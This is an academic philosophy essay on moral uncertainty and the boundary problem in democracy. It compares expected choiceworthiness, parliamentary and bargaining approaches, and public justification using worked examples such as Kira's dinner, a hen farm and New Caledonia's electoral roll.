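Valentini avoids the regress in much the same way as Arrhenius, by treating the choice of an electorate as a matter for argument. The circle is harder to avoid, because people who disagree about the electorate often also disagree about the values that should decide it. Her method works well for university hiring, where everyone wants good teaching and research and disputes are mostly about how to get them. In New Caledonia, loyalists could appeal to the equality of all long-term residents, while supporters of independence could appeal to the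 self-determination of a colonised people. Both could follow her method and arrive at the electorate they already favoured.

Still, when there are several values to appeal to, people can accept the same electorate for different reasons. In 1998 the loyalists could accept a restricted electoral roll for the sake of peace, and the independence parties as a partial remedy for colonisation. Neither side had to adopt the other's view of who belonged to the people.

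## Giving votes to moral theories instead of to beings

Someone who can't decide whether the loyalists or the independence parties are right about who belongs to New Caledonia may still have to take a position on its electoral roll. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. She may know all the facts but not which moral framework is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government that knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect present and future people, but not how to weigh their interests against each other. They ask how a decision-maker should act given its credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each framework.

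Most answers let moral theories themselves influence the decision, in proportion to the credence given to each or in some similar way. If this works, a group might not have to settle which beings may take part before it decides what it owes them.

### Kira's dinner

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the main methods using one example. Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, but she is unsure which animals matter, and she takes seriously a strict rule against eating pork.

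| Theory | Kira's credence | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pie |
| The welfare of pigs and many other animals matters, but that of clams is negligible | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the theory she thinks most likely, she orders the pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. The method also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each version has only 9 per cent, so this person would follow egoism. Views that include animals are easy to divide because their supporters disagree about which animals count, and a humans-only view can rank first merely because of that disagreement.

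Kira could instead pick the dinner most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50 per cent. But this method ignores how much is at stake. If only humans matter, she loses just a little pleasure by making the worst choice, whereas the linguine involves killing animals that count if clams matter.

A more popular method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given theory. Kira multiplies each option's score under each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord do not supply scores, so these are invented. On the three welfare theories, the pie is worth 2 units more to Kira than the curry, and the linguine 1 unit more, but killing an animal that matters subtracts 100. Under the rule against pork, the pie scores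 −100 and the other dinners 0. The linguine's total is then 0.4 + 0.3 − 9.9 = −9.2, the pie's is −58.4 and the curry's is 0. By this method Kira should order the curry, which is also the result Newberry and Ord expect. Even her 10 per cent credence that clams matter is enough to rule out the linguine.

### Why this seems to break the circle

In a vote, somebody has to decide whether clams get proxies before those proxies can affect the result. Kira took the clams' interests into account without first making that decision, because she thought they might matter. A government could consider future people in the same way, without appointing anyone to speak for them.

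The method also seems fairer to the narrow and wide views about whether group B should vote alongside group A, because a list of theories can include both views, whereas any list of voters favours one. Arrhenius argued that we should use evidence and argument to work out who ought to vote, and we can use these methods to decide what to do when the arguments leave us unsure.

However, weighing theories can take account of a being's moral status without giving it standing. In 1959, a Swiss man could have carefully weighed every theory, including the theory that women should vote, and still have been the only person in his household to cast a ballot. Weighing theories may be all anyone can do for clams, but Swiss women were asking to cast ballots themselves.

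### One per cent against ninety-nine

Suppose a town council must decide whether to allow a farm with 10,000 hens. If only humans matter, the farm does 10 units of good. If hens matter too, it does 10,000 units more harm than good. The council is 99 per cent sure that only humans matter. The expected benefit is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and the expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the council should refuse. It should refuse even if it puts the chance that hens matter at just over about one in a thousand.

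More is generally at stake under theories on which more beings matter, because a decision can harm more of them. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a woman, Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving insect suffering, although she is almost sure that this is worthless.

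Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and it makes a list of theories less neutral than it looked. Even a little credence in the wide view tends to settle the decision, because that view counts more beings. If someone added a theory on which bacteria matter, the council would have to give it an extremely low credence to stop it from dominating every decision about hygiene.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is always a mistake. They describe someone who is 60 per cent sure that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent sure it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, it seems sensible for her to give it up. So the stakes should matter to some extent, but it is hard to say how much.

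The calculation also assumes that different theories measure choiceworthiness in the same units. This is fairly plausible for the hen farm, because the good it does for people can be the same on both views and so serve as a common measure. It is harder to say how many units of welfare equal a violation of an absolute rule against pork.

### Limiting the influence of large numbers

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person, and the other is equally likely to contain four people or nobody. The robot has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which scores trying to save the four at −1 and helping the collapsed person at −2. It has 1 per cent credence in a duty-based theory, which scores abandoning the collapsed person at −10,000 and helping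 him at −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 for trying to save the four and −12 for helping the collapsed person, so the robot follows the theory in which it has only 1 per cent credence.

They propose either discarding the most extreme scores before averaging or replacing the average with the median score, weighted by credence. Either remedy would let utilitarianism decide in this case, provided that under the first the robot discards enough of the extremes. But the most extreme scores often come from views that recognise more beings, so these remedies are likely to remove those views' scores first. When there are only two theories, the weighted median is the score from the theory with more than half the credence. Under that rule, a council that was 60 per cent sure that only humans matter would allow the farm no matter how many hens it had.

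*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht 2023) gives each theory the same number of votes to spread over the options. One example compares a world of a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each to a world of a hundred people with 101 each. A theory that values total well-being gives almost all of its 100 votes to the larger world. A theory that values average well-being prefers the smaller world, but only by 50.25 votes to 49.75. The total view would win even if our credence in it were only about half of one per cent, so fixing the number of votes does not always prevent a very unlikely theory from deciding the outcome.

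The method has the opposite effect on the hen farm. If the option each view ranks lower scores zero, all of that view's votes go to the other option. The 99 per cent view then wins whether the farm has 10,000 hens or ten billion. Leicht accepts that views with very high stakes will have limited influence, though he suggests that people might reasonably give such views more credence in large-scale decisions. This seems doubtful for the farm, since adding hens does not make it more likely that a hen matters.

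Capping a theory's influence also can't solve the whole problem. Heiyau mostly doubts whether insects are sentient, which is at least partly a question of fact. Even if she had no moral uncertainty and was sure that all sentient beings matter, that single theory would require her to multiply a tiny chance of sentience by an enormous number of insects, and she would reach the same conclusion.

### A parliament of theories

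The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates negotiate before they vote, and can propose compromises or trade their votes on one question for votes on another. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority.

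Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should expect a lottery, but that the option with the most votes should win. This keeps an unpopular option from winning by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the trick, but the delegates are imaginary, so they need not notice it.

Kira's parliament has 100 delegates. Sixty strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on the curry.

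In the council's parliament, the hens have one delegate in a hundred, and a larger farm would not give them any more. That delegate could still promise her vote on roads and schools in return for votes against the farm. She therefore has some way to act on how much the farm matters to her, though with one vote she can't offer much. (A parliament of persons would also have to deal with spoilers, who threaten to make everyone worse off unless they get their way.)

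The parliament can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose each of three theories has a third of the delegates. The first ranks pie over linguine over curry, the second ranks linguine over curry over pie, and the third ranks curry over pie over linguine. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer pie to linguine, a different two-thirds prefer linguine to curry, and another two-thirds prefer curry to pie. Considering all of one's decisions together would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree on. Newberry and Ord cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent in this way. If he is right, an approach that avoids fanaticism must be too timid or inconsistent.

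### What happens without a deal

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined negotiations with a formula based on the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, one chooses the option that maximises

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂).

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's scores on the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the scores of the disagreement point, the outcome if the two sides fail to agree. The differences u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ are what each side gains from an agreement. If the credences are equal, the best option is the one with the largest product of the two gains. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 10,000 would add the same amount to every option's total and leave the choice unchanged, so the theories do not need a common unit.

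When a union bargains with an employer, the disagreement point, meaning what happens if they fail to agree, might be a strike. Moral theories do not really bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several substitutes: the worst available score on each theory, a lottery that follows each theory with a probability equal to its credence, or a baseline such as doing nothing.

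The choice can matter a great deal. In one example, Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans do.

| Proposal | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

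Abdullah would never fund the rat experiments, because cash is better on both theories. Suppose he ignores them, gives the theories equal credence and uses the worst remaining scores, 10 and 0, as the disagreement point. Eradicating the disease then gives gains of 5 and 9, with a product of 45. The product is 0 for cash and for leaflets, so he chooses eradication. If he includes the rat experiments, the disagreement point falls to −50 and 0. Cash now gives gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, while eradication gives 65 and 9, with a product of 585, so he chooses cash. Including the experiments has changed his decision and left the animals worse off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take such effects as a reason to leave proposals like this out when setting the disagreement point.

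Even with a careful choice, the formula does not always prevent fanaticism. If the council uses the worst score on each theory as the value of failing to agree, the formula recommends a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of allowing the hen farm. But suppose failing to agree would be exactly as bad as the farm on the view that hens matter, and 1,000 units worse than having no farm on the view that only humans matter. The formula then rejects the farm outright, although the view that hens matter has only 1 per cent credence. This happens because the humans-only side would lose so much from disagreement that it has very little bargaining power.

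The result can also depend on which decisions one considers together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate money to help homeless people or to prevent human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories that disagree on both questions, but each has much more at stake on a different question. If she applies the formula to the questions separately, she should flip a coin for each. If she applies it to them together, she should follow each theory on the question where it has more at stake. Whoever groups the questions can therefore change the outcome, much as Goodin worried that whoever sets a village's agenda can control who gets to vote.

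In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version of 2024 leaves open which approach is better.

Decisions about money have a more natural disagreement point. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes an approach that gives each theory's representative a share of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in that theory. If the representatives fail to agree, each could spend its own share. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that some philanthropists already divide their donations in roughly this way. It is less clear how a group could divide a decision about whether B may vote.

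### Whose credences should a group use?

Kira can use her own credences, but the members of a group will have different ones. MacAskill and colleagues ask what to do given a set of credences, and say little about which credences to have. Newberry and Ord also take credences as given, as if "the Parliament manifests mid-session", after someone has decided how many delegates each theory gets.

Szabo and colleagues define a theory's credence as the extent to which a given society advocates it. The robot is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism because the vast majority of its stakeholders support it. Credence therefore measures popularity, so somebody must decide who the stakeholders are. Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers of machines meant to follow society's views must likewise first define society. He adds that designers who avoid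 combining people's views still have to decide whether to count future generations, or the machine itself.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish two tasks that are easy to confuse: weighing different moral theories' evaluations of the same options, and turning several individuals' preferences or judgements into a collective choice. Their example is a program that decides whether to remove a social media post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph of a naked child in wartime. The program could weigh a theory that emphasises the child's dignity against one that emphasises historical memory. It could also follow a poll, but then someone would have to choose whom to ask. The woman in the photograph is still alive, and one vote among millions might not give her enough say. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's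 views does not avoid difficult moral choices, because designing the procedure requires them too.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, agrees that adding up people's views doesn't seem to settle who has standing. He argues that democratic procedures can still make a decision legitimate, because people have actively endorsed it. This is a good reason to consult people, but it does not help those the procedure leaves out.

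A group that weighs moral theories by its members' average credence in them still has to decide who its members are before it can calculate the average, even though the weighting was meant to make that decision unnecessary. Suppose the sixty members of A who support the narrow view each have a credence of 0.1 in the wide view, while the other forty and all fifty members of B each have a credence of 0.8. The average credence in the wide view is 0.38 if only A counts and 0.52 if B counts too.

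Averaging can also override people who agree. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for building moral credences from people's judgements can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. In an invented example of another way this can happen, two councillors consider banning the hen farm, which would leave people 10 units worse off if hens do not matter. One thinks a ban would do 10,000 units of good if hens matter, but has a credence of only 0.0005 that they do. The other has a credence of 0.4, but thinks the ban would then do only 10 units of good. Both oppose the ban. If the council averages their credences and their estimates separately, the expected benefit is about 1,002 units and the expected loss about 8, so it imposes the ban despite their opposition.

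A group could instead use the credences that the evidence justifies, whatever its members believe. MacAskill and colleagues allow for this. But someone must still judge what the evidence justifies, and members of A and B may disagree about that too. Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt connect moral uncertainty with the idea that laws should be justifiable to all reasonable people, which requires a view about who is reasonable.

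### Votes worth a fraction

A group can use a credence to decide how much a vote should count. In the invented example, if each vote from B counts as a fraction p of a vote, the wide view gets 40 + 50p votes and the narrow view gets 60, so the wide view wins only if p is greater than 0.4.

With the average credences above, the choice of electorate still decides the result. If the group averages only A's credences, p is 0.38 and the wide view loses 60 to 59. If it includes B's, p is 0.52 and the wide view wins 66 to 60. But if the sixty supporters of the narrow view had a credence of 0.15 in the wide view instead of 0.1, A's average would be 0.41, and the wide view would win whichever average the group used. So doubt among the people who already have votes can make the starting electorate matter less.

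The group might also reset p after each vote to the wide view's share of the weighted total:

new p = (40 + 50p) / (100 + 50p).

If B starts with no votes, p rises to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.52. If B starts with whole votes, p falls to 0.6, then 0.538, then 0.527. Either way, p settles near 0.525, and the wide view wins by about 66 to 60. With whole votes, each electorate would have voted to keep itself.

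In the reversed example, the wide view's only supporters are sixty members of A, so its share is 60 / (100 + 50p). If B starts with no votes, p becomes 0.6, then 0.462, 0.488 and 0.482, and settles near 0.483. With whole votes, the group would have alternated between admitting and excluding B forever.

This stability depends on everyone continuing to accept the rule. At 0.483, the narrow view leads by about 64 to 60, so most of the weighted vote is for giving B no votes. At 0.525 in the original example, most of it is for giving B whole votes. Nobody in either example believes a member of B should have about half a vote. If the majority could change the rule, the group could return to whole votes and bring back the original problem.

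The weight has a resting point because the rule is continuous, so a small change in the old weight never makes the new one jump. When the old weight is 0, the new one can't be lower, and when the old weight is 1, the new one can't be higher. A graph of the new weight against the old must therefore meet the line where the two are equal. This argument fails for whole votes. In the reversed example, they set the new weight to 1 if the old one is below 0.4 and to 0 if it is above, so the graph jumps across the line.

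Continuity doesn't guarantee that there is only one resting point. The rule above has one because each round reduces the difference between any two starting weights to less than a third of what it was. Suppose the group instead gives B no weight if the wide view's share is below 45 per cent and full weight if it is above 55 per cent, with the weight rising evenly in between. This rule is also continuous. But in the original example, a group that starts without B gives the wide view 40 per cent and keeps B out, while a group that starts with B gives it 60 per cent and keeps B in, so the starting electorate again decides the outcome. There is a third resting point where B's weight is about 0.31, but a small change in either direction would lead the group away from it.

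### Popularity as evidence

Even a unique resting point would only show how many people support each view. If B had 500 members instead of 50, all still in favour of the wide view, the weight in the original example would settle near 0.89 instead of 0.525, even though nobody had offered a new argument for the wide view. In New Caledonia, either side could make its view of who belongs look more credible by encouraging people who share that view to move there.

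Between 1959 and 1971, support for women's suffrage roughly doubled among Swiss men who voted. If a moral view's popularity were the right measure of credence in it, women's claim to the vote would have become about twice as likely to be sound in those twelve years.

A theory's popularity is still some evidence for it if people form their opinions independently and are usually right about such matters. But Swiss men had a privilege to protect, and many had probably adopted the opinions of those around them. Beings that have no opinion on the question do not affect a theory's popularity. To decide how much credence to give the view that hens matter, a council would do better to look at the evidence that hens feel pain and the arguments about whether feeling pain is enough for moral status.

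## Justifying laws to "all reasonable people"

Suppose the town council stops looking for the right credences and looks for laws that people with different moral frameworks can all accept. Political philosophers known as political liberals recommend something close to this. They say the state should enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person, a requirement they call public justification.

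The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. He thought that honest, intelligent people in a free society would always disagree about religion and morality, because they weigh difficult evidence in light of different experiences. He inferred, as *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* explains, that a state relying on one religion or moral philosophy would coerce people for reasons they reasonably reject, since state power always rests on the threat of force. Rawls therefore wanted constitutions to rest on principles that one could reasonably expect all citizens, as free and equal people, to endorse.

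On this view, even a true doctrine can be the wrong basis for a law. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) imagines a pope who knows God's will directly. The pope would be right about everything, but it would not follow that the state may use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

Public justification still requires knowing whose objections count, although it seems to avoid the boundary problem because nobody has to vote. As Estlund explained in Cato Unbound's *General Acceptability Doesn't Presuppose Democracy* (2006), the test is whether people could accept a law, whether or not they ever did. A philosopher could apply this test alone once she knew whose objections to consider.

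### Too many vetoes or too few

If everyone's objections counted, a law against murder would have to satisfy murderers. Estlund thinks nobody wants a test that lets Nazis block otherwise sensible laws. But the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that laws affect unreasonable people as much as anyone else, so if the state needs other people's agreement, it should need theirs too. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, answers that unreasonable people's lives still matter, and that they keep their votes and their freedom of speech and lose only the power to make a law illegitimate by objecting to it.

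This is close to the distinction between moral status and standing. Besch (2013), in *On Political Legitimacy, Reasonableness, and Perfectionism*, separates moral concern for a person from what he calls discursive standing, which she has when actions that affect her must be justified by reasons she could accept. Some political liberals would justify laws to an unreasonable woman, Betty, by asking what she would accept if she were reasonable. Besch points out that this gives standing to an imaginary, improved Betty. If the real Betty disagrees, these liberals take her disagreement as further evidence that she is unreasonable.

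Barrett and Schmidt (2024) point out in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* that the test can fail in two ways. If the class of reasonable people is too wide, hardly any law will pass it. Suppose there are 100 reasonable points of view, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of ruling out any given law. About 37 per cent of laws will pass. With 1,000 points of view, only about one in 23,000 will.

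If the class of reasonable people is too narrow, the test adds nothing to the moral view of whoever defined it. A utilitarian could say that only utilitarians are reasonable, and the state could then justify exactly the laws that utilitarianism supports.

Political liberals have found it hard to stay between these extremes. Charles Larmore, for example, defined reasonableness as the free and open exercise of the basic capacities of reason. Besch objects that Nazis and religious fundamentalists can also reason freely and coherently, and that liberal principles would not survive their objections. He argues that political liberals have to build much more into the definition to get liberal results. In Rawls's version, reasonable people want fair terms of cooperation, accept the essentials of democracy and avoid relying on disputed doctrines when they justify political principles.

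### Estlund's argument about redheads

Estlund (1998) found a deeper problem in the requirement itself. In *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, he states the requirement in a general form, in which a doctrine may serve as a premise in justifying laws only if it is acceptable to every member of some group C, and nobody else's acceptance is necessary. For political liberals, C is the set of reasonable citizens.

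The requirement is itself a doctrine that political liberals use to justify some laws and reject others. Estlund sees no good reason to exempt it from its own test. A liberal who exempted it would be imposing a controversial moral principle on people who conscientiously reject it, which the principle forbids. The requirement must therefore be acceptable to every member of C.

Suppose C is the set of redheads. Many redheads would find it absurd that laws must be acceptable to all redheads but not necessarily to anyone else, so the requirement would fail its own test. Estlund says it might still be true, but nobody could use it to justify laws. To pass, the requirement must name what Estlund calls an insular group, one whose members all agree that each of them, and nobody else, has the power to reject doctrines.

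Insularity is stricter than being self-supporting because it requires unanimity rather than just a majority. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the narrow and wide views are both self-supporting, but neither picks out an insular group. Forty members of A reject the narrow view's electorate, and sixty reject the wide view's.

Even so, more than one group can be insular. Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a sect many of whose members died in a 1993 battle with federal authorities at Waco, Texas. Each member may have thought that all Branch Davidians, and only they, should have the power of rejection.

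Imagine an island with 100 adults. Seventy of them follow various religions but all regard everyone as free and equal, and they agree that laws must be acceptable to everyone who shares that view but need not be acceptable to anyone else. The other thirty belong to a sect and agree that laws must be acceptable to all its members but need not be acceptable to anyone else. Both groups are insular. A ban on Saturday work is acceptable to the whole sect but not to all of the seventy, while a law protecting the right to publish attacks on religion is acceptable to all of the seventy but not to the sect.

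The members of each group recognise one another, so mutual recognition can't show which group has the authority. The islanders can't give both groups the power of rejection, because under each group's requirement the other group lacks it. The seventy's greater numbers don't help, because the sect does not accept a count of all the islanders and would be just as insular if it had three members.

Rawls thought political liberalism could avoid claiming that its principles were true and claim only that they were reasonable. Estlund concludes that political liberals must claim truth for the requirement itself. They must say it is true that reasonable citizens have the power of rejection, and false that the Branch Davidians do. They need not claim truth for anything else. An official can justify a rule about smoking by citing a government agency's finding that smoking causes cancer, even if he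 privately doubts the finding, as long as he is right that the agency's findings have this authority.

Estlund admits that a sect member can just as easily claim that her own requirement is true. He replies that at most one of these claims is correct, whether or not anyone knows which. His answer resembles Arrhenius's view that the right electorate is a matter for argument, and it has the same limits. It explains how one group could have authority that the other lacks, but an islander who is unsure which group has it can find out only by arguing about the moral views that divide them.

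### Neighbours on a scale

The seventy islanders agreed perfectly about who belonged in their group. Lister doubts that the holders of any plausible range of reasonable views would.

Suppose we can place moral views on a scale from 0 to 10, and everyone regards a view as reasonable if it lies within 3 points of their own. If the requirement covers views from 2 to 8, the people at the two ends are 6 points apart and don't regard each other's views as reasonable. If it covers only views from 4 to 6, everyone in the range regards everyone else's view as reasonable, but someone at 4 also regards views at 2 and 3 as reasonable, which the requirement excludes. Widening the range makes it less likely that the people in it all regard one another's views as reasonable, and narrowing it makes it more likely that they also regard views outside it as reasonable.

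For the range from 4 to 6 to be insular, someone at 6 would have to accept a view at 4, two points away, but reject one at 6.1, and Lister finds it hard to see why she would. A defender could deny that reasonableness comes in degrees. But its usual signs, such as a willingness to see things from other people's points of view, do come in degrees, and Lister adds that a person can have too much of this willingness as well as too little.

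Another defence is that people need to agree only on a rule, and can disagree about how it applies. Two redheads might both accept that redheads have the power of rejection but disagree about whether Andrew is one. This defence works best when how clearly people belong to a group doesn't affect where they draw its boundary. That is probably true of redheads, but barely reasonable people are likely to have a different idea of reasonableness from clearly reasonable people.

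Lister also points out that a rule requiring unanimity needs a default that applies if nothing gets everyone's approval. For political liberals the default is the absence of state power, but people can reasonably disagree about which option that is. For example, if a state already punishes assault in public, a new law against domestic assault extends its power over violent husbands, but the state will also stop treating someone who defends a beaten wife as an attacker.

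The Swiss vote of 1959 shows how much the default could matter. If the men who voted against women's suffrage counted as reasonable, nobody could justify equal voting rights to every reasonable person. But nobody could justify letting only men vote either, since many women objected to it. Both arrangements also involve a state that makes and enforces laws. Who could vote would therefore have depended on the default, and people who disagreed about suffrage would have disagreed about the default too.

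A theory can escape the demand for insularity by requiring only that a law be acceptable to all reasonable people, each for her own reasons. The reasons behind the law, including the requirement itself, then need not be acceptable to everyone. Lister thinks this removes the self-application problem. Someone still has to say who counts as reasonable, but reasonable people no longer have to agree with the answer.

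### Must a reasonable person accept the test?

Estlund has a simpler way to secure insularity. In *Democratic Authority*, he calls people whose objections count "qualified", and proposes that a person is qualified only if she accepts the correct account of who is qualified. Anyone who disagrees with that account is therefore not qualified.

The philosopher David Copp called this an ad hoc way to save the theory, and asked why his objections should stop counting merely because he rejects the requirement. Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, answers with the example of Mary. She has sensible views about most things, but thinks that nobody who is mistaken about anything has a claim to an acceptable justification. It seems right to disqualify her because of her view about who is qualified. Estlund argues that the question of who is qualified is as central to political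 justification as the equality of the races and sexes, and that a qualified person must hold the correct view on such central matters.

Mary is a good example of someone whose error about this subject disqualifies her, but she is an extreme case because she would ignore almost everybody. Suppose Tom agrees with Estlund about everything except that he would let a few additional eccentric views block a law. If Estlund is right, Tom is also wrong about the boundary, but only by being slightly too generous. Insularity requires that he lose the power to object too, and it is much harder to see why he should.

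Lister also objects that the true standard, whatever it turns out to be, can't fail a test that requires acceptance only from people who accept that standard. Some people who believe in human equality might reject a given requirement, so it could fail a test that depended on all of them accepting it. A test that the standard can't fail is no better than an exemption, which Estlund had rejected as dogmatic. The objection seems correct, since a sect could also pass the test by declaring that anyone who doubts its authority is unqualified.

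Copp also thought that a justification should have to satisfy only points of view that some citizen actually holds. Estlund lets any possible qualified objection defeat a law, even one that everyone alive accepts, because people change their minds and he thinks it would be wrong to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification he accepted as a student. But counting possible objections also makes any law harder to justify, since there are more potential objectors.

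Another critic, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, called Estlund's positive argument for the requirement "very modest". Estlund largely agrees. He describes the requirement as an attractive provisional assumption, which one defends against objections and then explores to see whether it leads to a good theory. He notes that Darwin built his theory of evolution without good evidence for how parents pass on traits, but he denies that a theory's merits prove its assumptions. His approach is sensible, but it gives the thirty sect members little reason to accept that their objections do not count.

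Gaus, in *On seeking the truth (whatever that is) through democracy*, examines Estlund's related claim that democracy is the best generally acceptable way to find the truth. Gaus thinks that if people who call a law just mean that it is just for their own community, discussion can improve their judgement only if the participants are the members of that community. Estlund accepts this and limits his claim to voters who ask a common question, such as what is just for "our community". In New Caledonia, loyalists and supporters of independence could not assume they shared such a question, because they disagreed about who "we" were.

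### Liberals justifying laws to liberals

The philosopher Jonathan Quong openly accepts that the class of reasonable people is narrow. He counts citizens as reasonable only if they embrace core liberal commitments, such as the freedom and equality of all citizens. He thinks political liberals must work out which laws these citizens could justify to one another despite disagreeing about religion and the good life, but need not justify laws to people who reject those commitments.

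This makes it much less likely that no law will pass, without pretending that everyone shares liberalism's premises. Liberals still have plenty to settle among themselves. On the island, the seventy might disagree about whether the state should pay for religious schools. Under Quong's approach, they would look for arguments that each of them could accept without changing religion.

The approach gives the thirty no reason to accept the seventy's laws. Critics call it sectarian because it lets the state coerce people who hold non-liberal views without owing them a justification. They compare it to perfectionism, the view that the state may promote valuable ways of life even if some citizens reject them. A perfectionist can copy Quong's method by defining reasonable citizens as those who share her ideals about how to live, asking which laws they could justify to one another, and claiming that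 her laws are justifiable to all reasonable citizens. To explain why his definition of reasonable citizens is the right one, Quong has to defend liberal ideals directly, as he would without public justification.

Besch suggests that political liberals start from a wider group and use an idea of reasonableness that everyone to whom their principles apply could accept. But he admits that this proposal has trouble meeting its own test, because the principles also apply to people who think that only those committed to liberal ideas deserve such respect. They can't consistently hold that view and accept the proposal.

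The philosopher Onora O'Neill tried to argue for a wide class without assuming from the start that the class should be wide. She argued that when we act on other people, we already assume that they are separate agents who are connected to us and whom we can hurt, so we can't consistently leave them out of the class. Besch replies that someone who intends to hurt or humiliate another person makes the same assumptions, and is inconsistent only if they also believe that everyone they can hurt has standing. He concludes that the case for a wide class must rest on the claim that it is good to give people this kind of respect, whether or not they all agree that it is.

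### Public justification that high stakes can override

Barrett and Schmidt look to moral uncertainty for support for public justification. A government that does not know which moral theory is right can enforce a law it shouldn't, or fail to enforce one it should. Public justification makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely, so it is a good policy only if the first is usually worse.

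They give several reasons to think so. An objection from a reasonable person is some evidence that a law is wrong. Political liberals may also be right that forcing laws on people who reasonably reject them is disrespectful or destabilising, and no plausible theory implies that public justification is bad in itself. Similarly, many theories contain a presumption against coercion, but none contains a presumption in favour of it.

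These reasons are stronger if laws have to meet only a low standard. Suppose two reasonable people both think that having no law on some subject would be a disaster. Each has a favourite law that the other considers disastrous, and both find a third law tolerable. The state can enforce the third law if laws only have to be tolerable to everyone, but it could enforce none of them if laws had to be everyone's first choice. If a law fails even the lower standard, some reasonable person thinks it is seriously wrong.

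The argument fails when people disagree about which beings matter. Barrett and Schmidt imagine a tax on meat that would greatly reduce animal suffering. Some reasonable people reject it because they think animals have no moral status. But farming kills more than 100 billion animals a year, and even someone with a credence of 0.05 that factory farming is wrong should find it disastrous if she maximises expected choiceworthiness. Barrett and Schmidt see the same problem with future generations and people in distant countries. In each case, a strict rule that laws must be justified to all reasonable people would let those who deny that certain beings matter block laws that protect those beings.

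Barrett and Schmidt could avoid the problem by calling such people unreasonable, but they decline because the view that animals lack moral status is common and some philosophers defend it. They also consider counting people as reasonable only if they take the stakes into account whenever they are uncertain, but this would reduce the "public" to a small minority, mostly academic philosophers. Instead, they weaken the principle by treating public justification as a weighty consideration that a government may override when the moral stakes are high. It counts for more when more reasonable people object and when they object more strongly.

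### A thinner idea of reasonableness

For this argument, the reasonable people must largely be those whose views have a significant probability of being right. They need not be liberals or live in the same country, although Barrett and Schmidt give outsiders' objections less weight. A hen has no view about the law, so she can't be reasonable in this sense. Like the clams in Kira's dinner, she counts only through the moral theories on which she matters.

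Barrett and Schmidt set no figure for "significant". Suppose it means at least 5 per cent, and two councillors are considering a ban on cages for hens. Some people object to the ban because they think hens don't matter. The first councillor is 97 per cent confident that hens matter, which leaves 3 per cent for the objectors' view. The second is 40 per cent confident, which leaves 60 per cent. By this test, the first councillor should consider the objectors unreasonable and the second should consider them reasonable. Suppose also that the ban's burden on people counts as 10 units against it, and that overriding reasonable objections counts as another 50.

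| Benefit of the ban if hens matter | Expected benefit (first councillor) | Expected benefit (second councillor) | Cost if the objectors are unreasonable | Cost if they are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 970 | 400 | 10 | 60 |
| 50 units | 48.5 | 20 | 10 | 60 |

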